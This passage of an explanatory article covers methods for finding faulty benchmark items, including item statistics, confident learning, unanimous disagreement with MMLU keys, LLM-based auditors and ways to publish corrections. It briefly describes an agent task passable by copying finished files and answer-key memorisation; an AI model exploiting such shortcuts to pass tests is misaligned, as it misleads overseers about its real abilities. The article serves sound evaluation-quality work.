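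We can check a pair of questions in the invented table by multiplying the number of models that pass both by the number that fail both, then subtracting the number that pass only the first times the number that pass only the second. The result should be positive. It is 2 × 1 − 3 × 0 = 2 for questions 1 and 2, but 0 × 2 − 2 × 2 = −4 for questions 2 and 3.

Truong and colleagues use three statistics, none of which should be negative for a sound question:

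- The average *tetrachoric correlation* with the other questions. This treats each right or wrong mark as a sign of some hidden level of performance that was above or below a threshold, and estimates how closely the hidden levels for two questions move together.
- The *item scalability* score, which adds up the question's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce.
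- The *item-total correlation*, which compares the marks on the question with the models' total scores.

They first tried the three statistics on GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had identified 88 faulty questions. The statistics found errors sooner than two simpler measures of disagreement between models, but each missed some that the others caught. Flagging a question when any of the three looked suspicious found more errors in the end, while requiring all three to look suspicious gave a higher share of real errors at the start.

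The team then ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by tetrachoric correlation and had people review the top 50 in each. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MedQA, OpenBookQA, ThaiExam, the safety test AIR-Bench and four selections of MMLU subjects. Each had responses from 40 to 91 models. A native speaker checked the Thai questions, two licensed medical professionals checked the medical ones, and one of AIR-Bench's authors checked that test.

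On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the top 50 questions were faulty, a precision of 84%. In GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that the earlier review had missed. The reviewers read only the top 50 questions, so recall is unknown for the benchmarks without an earlier review.

The flagged questions had many kinds of fault besides wrong answer keys. One Thai question asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral ๗ (seven) in the exam paper as the similar ๓ (three), so no option was correct. An AIR-Bench prompt written in slang asks for a story about a scheming "bird", meaning a woman, who runs a technology company. Models that took the word literally and wrote about a bird got better safety scores than models that understood the slang.

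Some flags reflect a difference in values. Another Thai question asks what a doctor should do when the national anthem starts while they are running to an emergency. The keyed answer is to keep running by a route where nobody will see them, but the reviewer thought the doctor should simply run. Whether the keyed answer is an error depends on what the exam is meant to test.

The results improved with more models and more varied ones, as with Land and Bikel's indicator. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

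These methods assume that a test measures a single ability, which is only approximately true. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fitted IRT models to the responses of 1,000 language models and estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics subjects and ability in the rest. One number therefore describes most of a model's performance on MMLU. The assumption could fail badly on a test that mixes unrelated skills. If a law exam includes a few chess puzzles, and the models that are good at chess are poor at law, every puzzle will look faulty.

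### Confident learning

Confident learning, a method from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, works on datasets where every item belongs to one of a fixed set of classes. It compares each item's label with the probabilities a classifier assigns to each class. Northcutt and colleagues used it to find candidate errors in their audit of ten datasets.

The auditor splits the data into parts, trains the classifier on all parts but one, and has it predict the labels of the remaining part. Repeating this for each part gives predictions for every item. The auditor then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives the class on items with that label. An item is suspect if the classifier gives a class other than the item's label a probability above that class's threshold.

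Suppose a classifier sorts pages into letters and memos, and gives "memo" an average probability of 70% on pages labelled as memos. That average is the threshold for "memo", so a page labelled "letter" is suspect if the classifier gives it an 85% probability of being a memo, but not if it gives 60%, even though "memo" is still the more likely class. Each class has its own threshold because a classifier may give higher probabilities to some classes than to others.

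Flagging labels that differ from a trained classifier's predictions works well when mistakes are scattered. If annotators mislabel one memo in ten at random, the classifier still learns what memos look like from the other nine, and predicts "memo" for the mislabelled one. The method fails when annotators make the same mistake consistently. Suppose cheques belong under "budget", but annotators filed 90% of them under "invoice". The classifier learns to label cheques as invoices, so it misses the wrong labels and may flag the 10% that are right.

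A model trained on RVL-CDIP's original labels repeated most of the wrong ones. Having the model predict labels only for pages it was not trained on does not prevent this, because the same mistakes occur in every part of the data.

Exam questions need a different approach, because option C on one question has nothing in common with option C on the next. An auditor can use the probabilities that existing language models give to each option. Guo tried the equivalent with ImageNet's classifiers, ranking images by the average probability the 66 classifiers gave to the label. Of the images that all 66 had misclassified, 61% had wrong labels. In an equally long list of the images with the lowest average probability, 58% did. The two lists shared 77% of their images.

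### Twelve models against the MMLU key

A search for errors in MMLU also used unanimous disagreement with the answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes the preprint, which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released on December 1, 2026. They ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions. On 69 of these, all 12 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key.

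Yue and Vance reached a verdict on 63 of the 69 keys and found all 63 wrong. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of these cases. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had picked. Precision is therefore between 91% and 100%, depending on the six unresolved questions. The MMLU-Redux review by Gema and colleagues had already caught 34 of the errors, which gives independent support for those 34, while the other 29 were new.

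One disputed question asks what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer key lists both as falling. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

Recall was much lower. MMLU-Redux had corrected the keys of 85 questions in the comparison, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with the original key on only 34 of these, or 40%. Adding the 29 new errors to both figures gives 63 of 114, or 55%, but this overstates recall because nobody searched the remaining questions for errors both approaches missed.

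Such a strict rule should have low recall, because a single model can prevent a flag. If each of 12 models independently had a 93% chance of giving the right answer, all 12 would give it only 42% of the time. A model that had memorised the answer file would also prevent a flag on every wrong key it remembered.

Auditors can relax the rule to catch more errors, but this also produces more false alarms. The medical audit in *From Small to Large* (2026) found 94 questions that none of 12 models solved and for which at least eight models gave the same answer, different from the key. Claude Opus 5.5 examined the keys without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer then tried to defend each key it had criticised. The objections held up for 59 of the 94 questions (63%). Clinicians have not yet reviewed these verdicts.

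Smaller checks show what else can make many models miss a key:

- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice statistics question that no model or only one answered correctly. Two had wrong keys. The rest were very hard, needed an image or referred to another question.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) looked at the questions that most often defeated 15 models. Several required a legal document that the models had not received.
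- *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports hand checks of three questions on which models disagreed with the key. One had independent support for a wrong key, one was ambiguous, and one repeated a wrong option.

### Whether models err independently

Agreement among models on an answer marked wrong would be almost conclusive evidence of a data error if the models made their mistakes independently. Suppose three models each miss 30% of the questions on a four-option test, and their mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong options. They would all pick the same wrong option on about 0.3% of questions, or four or five out of 1,500.

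*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* found far more agreement than this. On 117 of the 1,500 questions in MMStar, three models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. When two of the models both chose an option other than the key, they chose the same one in 64–74% of cases. Shuffling the questions, so that one model's answer was paired with the other's answer to a different question, reduced this to 26–27%.

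That comparison overstates how often models share real mistakes, because it counts every answer that differs from the key as a mistake. If the key is wrong and two models give the right answer, it counts them as making the same mistake. Measuring shared mistakes accurately requires questions whose keys people have verified.

Still, models are likely to share some mistakes because they learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same misconceptions. A well-written trick question can also mislead many of them. If 12 models tend to make the same mistakes, their unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 12 independent opinions.

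Choosing models from different companies may not prevent shared mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared the mistakes of models acting as judges. Among pairs of different models, Google's Gemma and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen made the most similar mistakes, more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. That was one experiment with few models, but it means auditors should measure how much models' errors overlap instead of relying on company names. Land and Bikel did part of this by excluding models with very similar results, though they still consider their 114 models equivalent to fewer independent ones.

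Yue and Vance's results suggest that shared mistakes are not a serious problem for unanimous flags on MMLU, where the models were right in 61 of 63 cases. MMLU is easy for current models, so when they agree, their answer is usually correct. On questions near the limit of their ability, agreement is more likely to mean that the question misled them all into the same wrong answer, as may have happened with the six flagged items in GPQA Diamond.

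### Errors that leave no trace

Some errors do not change the pattern of responses, so a larger group of models or a better statistic will not reveal them.

If the text of a question leaks the answer, nearly every model gets it right. The results look the same as those for an easy question with a correct key, so an auditor has no reason to read the question.

Model responses don't reveal errors that the models share with the key. If the key repeats a popular misconception, models that have learned the same misconception will match it. An ambiguous question also goes unnoticed when most models read it the way the key does. The question about James's carriage stood out because its key was $75 and most models answered $105. If the key had been $105, the question would have been just as ambiguous, but most models would have matched the key.

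Checking model responses won't expose a wrong key on a question that no model can answer. If 100 models guess on a four-option question, about 25 will match the key whether the key is right or wrong. On a free-response test such as FrontierMath, every model scores zero on the question in both cases. These errors become visible only when some models can solve the problem, so a benchmark that passed a check one year may fail it the next.

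*Unanimous failures.* A method that compares models can't assess a question that all of them fail, because their results don't differ. Land and Bikel had set aside 27 such questions before fitting their curves, so they had to read them separately.

Model responses usually don't reveal wrong category labels, because a biology question filed under chemistry gets the same responses as it would under biology. A pattern may appear if the auditor analyzes the chemistry questions separately and the strongest chemistry models are poor at biology.

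Errors can also be so common that they determine which models look strong. Suppose the longest option is correct in 70% of the questions on a test. A model that always picks the longest option scores higher than a model that ignores length and knows the answers to 60% of the questions. The shortcut fails only on the other 30% of the questions, but the statistics would flag those as faulty because the higher-scoring model always gets them wrong and the lower-scoring one often gets them right.

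## Reviewing and correcting suspect questions

After a statistical check flags a question, someone still has to decide whether anything is wrong with it, and that decision is easy to bias. One question in PubMedQA, a test built from medical abstracts, asks whether the Barthel index alone is an adequate measure of outcome in stroke patients. The index measures how well a patient manages everyday tasks such as dressing. The answer key is "yes", but all 12 models in *From Small to Large* answered "no". A reviewer who sees the key or the models' answers before reading the abstract may side with whichever they saw first.

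### How to run a review

A sound review protects against both influences:

1. Mix the suspect questions with controls, drawn at random from the same benchmark, and don't tell the reviewers which are which.
2. Have the reviewer answer each question before seeing the key, and hide the tested models' responses.
3. Reveal the key and ask for a verdict: correct, wrong, out of date, ambiguous, or one of several defensible answers.
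4. Give every objection to a second reviewer whose job is to defend the key.
5. Send the remaining disputes to specialists, along with the reviewers' sources.

Randomly chosen control questions show how often reviewers object to ordinary questions. They also help estimate how many errors the flags missed. If reviewers confirm faults in 2 of 100 random questions from a test of 10,000, the whole test probably contains roughly 200 faulty questions, even if reviewers found only 30 among the flagged questions.

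Reviewers need to defend the answer key because a determined reader can find an exception to almost any short exam question. When specialists settle a dispute by discussion, their separate verdicts are still worth keeping, since an initial split is evidence that the question is ambiguous. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, a review of 14 studies, Moore and Diana (2026) recommend recording these disagreements.

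### The medical audit of November 2026

The audit in *From Small to Large* followed most of these steps. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 of the 3,076 questions in four medical benchmarks. The researchers shuffled the questions and hid the tested models' answers. Claude chose its own answer before rating the answer key, but it could see the key from the start, which may have influenced its choice. It objected to 136 questions, and the second reviewer, also a language model, upheld 125 of the objections.

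| Questions | Reviewed | First flags | Upheld | Wrong key | Outdated key | Another answer equally good | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 68 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All 12 models missed | 107 | 68 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Controls that all 12 models solved | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **612** | **136** | **125** | **22** | **3** | **37** | **63** |

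Only 25 of the 125 upheld objections concerned a wrong or outdated answer key. The other 100 concerned questions that had another equally good answer or unclear or flawed wording, so changing the key would not fix them.

Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points and barely changed the models' ranking. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro had tied at 86.83%, but after the removal Flash scored 89.87% and Pro 89.56%. These scores imply that Flash moved ahead because it had matched the disputed answer keys on only 19 of the removed questions, while Pro had matched them on 28.

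Much of the gain was inevitable because the removed questions included 65 that every model had missed. Deleting those 65 could only raise scores, and it accounts for about 1.9 of the 3 points that V4 Flash gained.

The auditor flagged none of the 60 controls, which shows that it did not object to questions indiscriminately. But with so few controls, up to about 5% of the questions that every model solved could still be faulty. The researchers also drew no controls from the remaining 1,076 questions, which some models missed but on which the four leading models agreed, so the audit gives no estimate of the errors there. The researchers have released the flagged questions with both reviewers' reasons so that clinicians can carry out the final step.

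### Why reviewing only failures inflates scores

Auditors can save time by reading only the questions that a model was marked wrong on, but this biases the corrected score upwards. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 50 have wrong answer keys. A model answers 40 of those 50 correctly but is marked wrong. On the other 10, it gives the same wrong answer as the key and is marked right. It also answers 900 of the remaining 950 items correctly, so its original score is 910. Reviewing only the answers marked wrong restores the 40 lost marks and raises the score to 950. Reviewing every item would also remove the 10 undeserved marks, giving the correct score of 940.

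| Review | Change in marks | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 910 (91%) |
| Failures only | +40 | 950 (95%) |
| All items | +40 − 10 = +30 | 940 (94%) |

If a model loses 40 marks because of wrong answer keys and gains 10 by matching other wrong keys, an auditor who reviews only the answers marked incorrect will restore the 40 but miss the 10. The corrected score will then be 10 marks too high.

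This bias also distorts comparisons between models. If a developer reviews only its own model's failures and then applies the corrected keys to every model, its model keeps the 10 undeserved marks, while a rival that answered those 10 questions correctly is still marked wrong on them.

Checking only the questions that nearly all models failed is fairer to rival models, but corrections still tend to raise scores. The August 2026 study *Beyond Accuracy* gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams and checked only those on which at most one model matched the answer key. It found two wrong keys, both in a high school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One gave "neither type of inference" instead of "population inference", and the other listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. Each correction added four points on that exam for every model that had chosen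 the new answer, while at most one of the 15 models could lose a mark.

The rule also misses any wrong key that two or more models match. Suppose each model answers a four-option question correctly 70% of the time, which is realistic given their overall accuracy of 55% to 78%. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other options, each model matches a wrong key 10% of the time. The chance that at most one of 15 models matches it is about 55%, so the rule would miss nearly half of such errors. The researchers found no wrong keys in the other two exams, but this is weak evidence that there were none.

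A statistician could have checked all 73 questions. For a larger test, auditors can review a random sample of the questions that models passed. In the 1,000-question example, a sample of 200 passed questions would contain about two with wrong keys, which is enough to show the problem exists but too few to measure it precisely.

### How well automated reviewers agree with people

Reviewing every item by hand is expensive, so several teams have given the work to language models. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, an AI agent that reads a task's instructions, files, tests and answer key, then reports each fault with evidence and a suggested fix. To rate severity, the agent estimates whether most of a hypothetical group of five experienced developers, given the instructions, could produce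 a solution that the tests accept. Difficulty alone does not count as a fault under this rule, but requirements that nobody could work out count as a major one.

Using Claude Opus 4.7, the tool flagged major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. The researchers checked only 56 of the flagged major faults by hand, and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. This sample came from 12 benchmarks, so the tool's precision may differ on others.

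Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents, offers a rare chance to measure an audit's recall because its maintainers had independently proposed fixes for 21 issues. Auto Benchmark Audit fully identified 14 of them and partly identified another 3. It also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had not listed, and a manual check confirmed some of these faults.

*Every Benchmark is Broken*, a smaller audit of the same benchmark by the blogger jonathanpgabor, used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well each task's tests covered its requirements. Of the 15 tasks with low ratings, two were false alarms, and the blogger lacked the expertise to judge three others. In one faulty task, an agent has to recover lost changes to a website, but the finished files are in a folder it can read, so it could pass by copying them. The benchmark's builders had missed such faults despite an average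 of three hours of human review per task. The blogger was a research fellow at Fulcrum, which develops a tool for these audits.

For multiple-choice questions, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, present a tool that looks for copies of a question online, shortcuts in its options and violations of 19 rules from education research. The rules require, for example, a single correct answer and plausible wrong options. The team compared the tool's judgments with human labels:

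| What the tool looks for | Best judge | Agreement with people | Agreement if a program never reported a flaw | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortcuts | GPT-5 | 82% | 64% | 0.61 |
| Writing flaws in AI benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 74% | 0.53 |
| Copies online | GPT-5 with Google search | 71% | 46% | 0.44 |
| Writing flaws in student exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 93% | 0.33 |

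Agreement alone can mislead, as the last row shows. The judge agreed with people on 86% of decisions about student exams, but flaws were so rare that a program that never reported one would have agreed more often. Kappa, which corrects for this, was lowest for those exams. The human labels are also imperfect. For the AI benchmarks, one researcher labelled all the questions and another labelled a sample, and they agreed on more than 80% of the sample for each type of flaw.

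Wrong answer keys may be harder for models to detect than clumsy wording. Moore and Diana cite a dental study in which GPT-4 found all seven duplicate questions but only one of six wrong or missing answers. Newer models would probably do better.

A clinical pharmacology study flagged a question when two models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Its reported rates correspond to catching 6 of 17 faulty questions and wrongly flagging 5 of 70 sound ones. Moore co-wrote five of the 14 studies in the review, including *BenchMarker*.

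Automated reviewers can also disagree with one another. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which each item contains two possible responses to a conversation and a label showing which one a person preferred. They measured how much a model's confidence in an item's label changed after seeing a similar labelled item. They flagged 450 of the 8,552 test items because their changes were unusually large or small compared with those of similar items.

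Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged item with the similar item that most contradicted it, and classified 191 labels as wrong. In one conversation, a person who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The response labeled as preferred suggests testing this by trying to drive. The rejected response recommends not driving if drunk and suggests a bus or an Uber.

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same cases. Each pair of the three models agreed on 60–68% of cases, and all three agreed on 48%. At least two models supported 118 of the reported errors, and all three supported 38. Song and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to differences in how strict the models were about calling a label wrong.

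A comparison with randomly chosen items shows that the flags helped but missed most of the errors. Gemini judged the label wrong in 31.5% of the flagged items and 18.4% of the random ones. If the 18.4% rate held for the whole test, Gemini would reject about 1,570 labels, with only about 9% of them among the 450 flagged items.

### When the reviewer shares the models' mistakes

A reviewing model that cannot see the tested models' answers cannot copy them, but it can still make the same mistakes independently. The reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, comes from Anthropic, and none of the 12 models in the medical audit did, but models from different companies can still share mistakes. On the 94 questions where at least eight models agreed on an answer other than the key, the reviewer chose the models' answer in 45 cases. We would expect this if the keys were wrong, but also if all the models had learned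 the same misconception.

Adding another model as a second reviewer only partly solves the problem. The medical audit's second reviewer rejected 11 of the 136 objections, or 8%, which could mean that the first reviewer was careful or that both made the same mistakes.

The HH-RLHF audit has the same uncertainty. Three other models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of all test items, but on 73–83% of the items that Gemini flagged as mislabelled. On the 38 items where all three reviewing models rejected the label, the rate was 87–95%. No person relabelled the items, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that models may agree partly because they share preferences.

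Shared preferences matter especially for HH-RLHF because it records what people prefer. The drink-driving label is bad by almost any standard. But in the training part of the dataset, Gemini also rejected labels that favoured a clarifying question over a direct answer, a choice that can be a matter of taste. If models' judgments replace people's labels on such items, the corrected test measures agreement with models more than with people.

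For coding tasks, it can also help to show the reviewer what the tested models did. Auto Benchmark Audit has a mode that reads recordings of agents attempting a task, together with the test results. These can reveal faults that are hard to see in the instructions, such as a missing program. But the reviewer also sees which agents failed, and may be too ready to blame the task. Removing every task flagged in this mode raised scores on five benchmarks by an average of 10.5%. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test as evidence that the agents' failures did not drive the extra findings.

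On average, only 53% of the major faults that the tool found with recordings were also rated major when it read the task files alone. A reviewer can reduce the risk of bias by giving a verdict from the task files first, then reading the recordings and noting any change to the verdict.

The best protection is evidence that does not depend on a model's opinion, such as a calculation, the original exam paper, or a specialist who has not seen any model's verdict. Auditors can also plant wrong answer keys that repeat popular misconceptions and count how many the reviewer catches. They still need to include sound questions as controls, to measure how often the reviewer wrongly objects.

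### Changing, rewriting, tagging or removing an item

Once reviewers confirm a fault, the benchmark's maintainers have four main options:

| Repair | When it suits | Effect on difficulty | Effect on coverage | New model runs needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the key | Exactly one option is right | The question is as hard as before | None | No, if the old responses are available |
| Rewrite the item | Information is missing or several answers are right | Can make it easier or harder | None if it still tests the same thing | Yes |
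| Tag the item | The fault is disputed or affects only some uses | Depends on which tags users exclude | Depends on which tags users exclude | No |
| Remove the item | Nobody can repair it | Depends on how hard the removed items were | Shrinks | No |

Removing faulty questions is simple, but it can reduce coverage of a subject. In the MMLU-Redux sample, 57% of virology questions were faulty. If the same rate applied to all 166 virology questions in the test, removing the faulty ones would leave about 71. Correcting the wrong answer keys and removing only the other faulty questions would leave about 126.

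Song and colleagues compared removing suspect items with repairing them. They made one version of the HH-RLHF test without the 191 items that Gemini flagged as wrong. In another, they reversed the labels of 142 of those items and removed the other 49. A model trained on the uncorrected data scored 68.45% on the original test, 69.19% after removal and 69.18% after repair. Repair kept 142 more items and gave almost the same score as removal, but a large difference was unlikely because the changes affected so little of the test.

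Removing faulty questions can also change rankings for reasons unrelated to the faults. When Balepur and colleagues removed questions that broke two or more writing rules, some of the 10 models moved by up to two places. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.927 with the original, compared with 0.986 when they removed the same number of questions at random. But as Moore and Diana point out, the remaining questions may differ from the removed ones in content and difficulty, so this does not prove that the writing errors caused the change.

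Tagging suspect questions preserves the original test and lets users decide which to exclude. But two groups may exclude different questions and report their scores under the same benchmark name, so they need to state which tags they used.

Rewriting can preserve coverage, but it often introduces new faults. Balepur and colleagues found this in two revised benchmarks:

- GoldenSwag, a revision of the everyday reasoning test HellaSwag, reduced the share of questions with several correct answers from 18% to 4%. The share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%.
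- MMLU-Pro, with its added options, raised the share of questions with several correct answers from 10% to 22%, and the share with implausible options from 7% to 17%. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes, and the key is "zero". A language model added "does not change" as a wrong option, although it means the same thing.

The team also asked three language models to repair questions from TruthfulQA, and told them which flaws BenchMarker had found. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten questions had a new flaw. These counts come from BenchMarker, so they include its errors.

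A rewritten question can read well but no longer test what the original did. Moore and Diana describe a study that used GPT-4o to revise 20 macroeconomics questions. Human experts found no writing flaws in 17 of the revised questions, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

Judges' connection to a project can also affect how they rate its revisions. In another study that Moore and Diana cite, 10 outside evaluators saw no significant overall difference between original and revised questions, while four of the study's authors preferred the revisions. The authors had also trained together in how to rate the questions, which may partly explain why the two groups' ratings differed. Maintainers can reduce this bias by having people compare the two versions without knowing which is new.

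### Publishing corrections

Readers can interpret a corrected score only if they know what changed. Good practice includes:

- **A version number.** It changes whenever the maintainers alter an item, key or grader, and every published score states it.
- **A change log.** It records what changed in each item and why.
- **A withdrawal list.** It gives the permanent identifiers of removed items, so that anyone can delete them from an older copy, as with the items withdrawn from OpenTWBench.
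- **The original items.** Other people can then check the repairs or reverse them.
- **Old and new scores for the same models.** Without these, readers cannot separate the effect of the corrections from real progress, as happened with FrontierMath version 2.

New versions of benchmarks often add harder tasks as well as corrections, which makes it difficult to tell why scores changed. The blogger jonathanpgabor proposes small releases that fix only the faulty tasks, with bug reports open to anyone, as in open-source software. Models would then need retesting only on the changed tasks, which would be about 11% of the test if maintainers fixed 10 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.

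A benchmark maintainer objected in a comment on the post that even this is harder than it sounds. Complex agent tests take a long time to run, and companies withdraw old models. Frequent changes also undermine a main purpose of a benchmark, which is to give everyone the same fixed set of tasks for comparing results over time.

The withdrawal of models is an obstacle to correcting questions. Grok 2 and Grok 4.1 were retired during the *Beyond Accuracy* study, so the researchers kept the models' old responses but could not collect new ones. Maintainers can re-mark stored responses after changing an answer key or removing an item, but they need new responses if they change the question itself. In that case, they can still compare retired and current models on the unchanged items.

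Maintainers can limit disruption by grouping fixes into occasional releases and keeping the old version available. Whether a new release is worthwhile depends partly on how many items are faulty. Correcting one item in 1,000 can change a score by at most about 0.1 points, so a note in the change log may be enough until the next release. If a tenth of the items need correcting, leaving the test unchanged keeps scores comparable, but serious errors continue to distort them.

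Correcting an item in a private benchmark can also expose it. Outside experts who review the question see it, as does any company whose servers run a reviewing model. A change log that quotes the question and its new answer may end up in a model's training data. Maintainers can instead publish the item's identifier, the type of fault and the effect on scores. *From Small to Large* similarly identifies five questions from the MedBullets benchmark only by number, because redistributing their text was not permitted.

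Outsiders cannot check whether a correction to a private question was right. If the maintainers publish part of the benchmark, outsiders can at least audit that part. Its error rate is a fair estimate of the private part's error rate only if the maintainers wrote and checked both parts in the same way and divided the questions at random.
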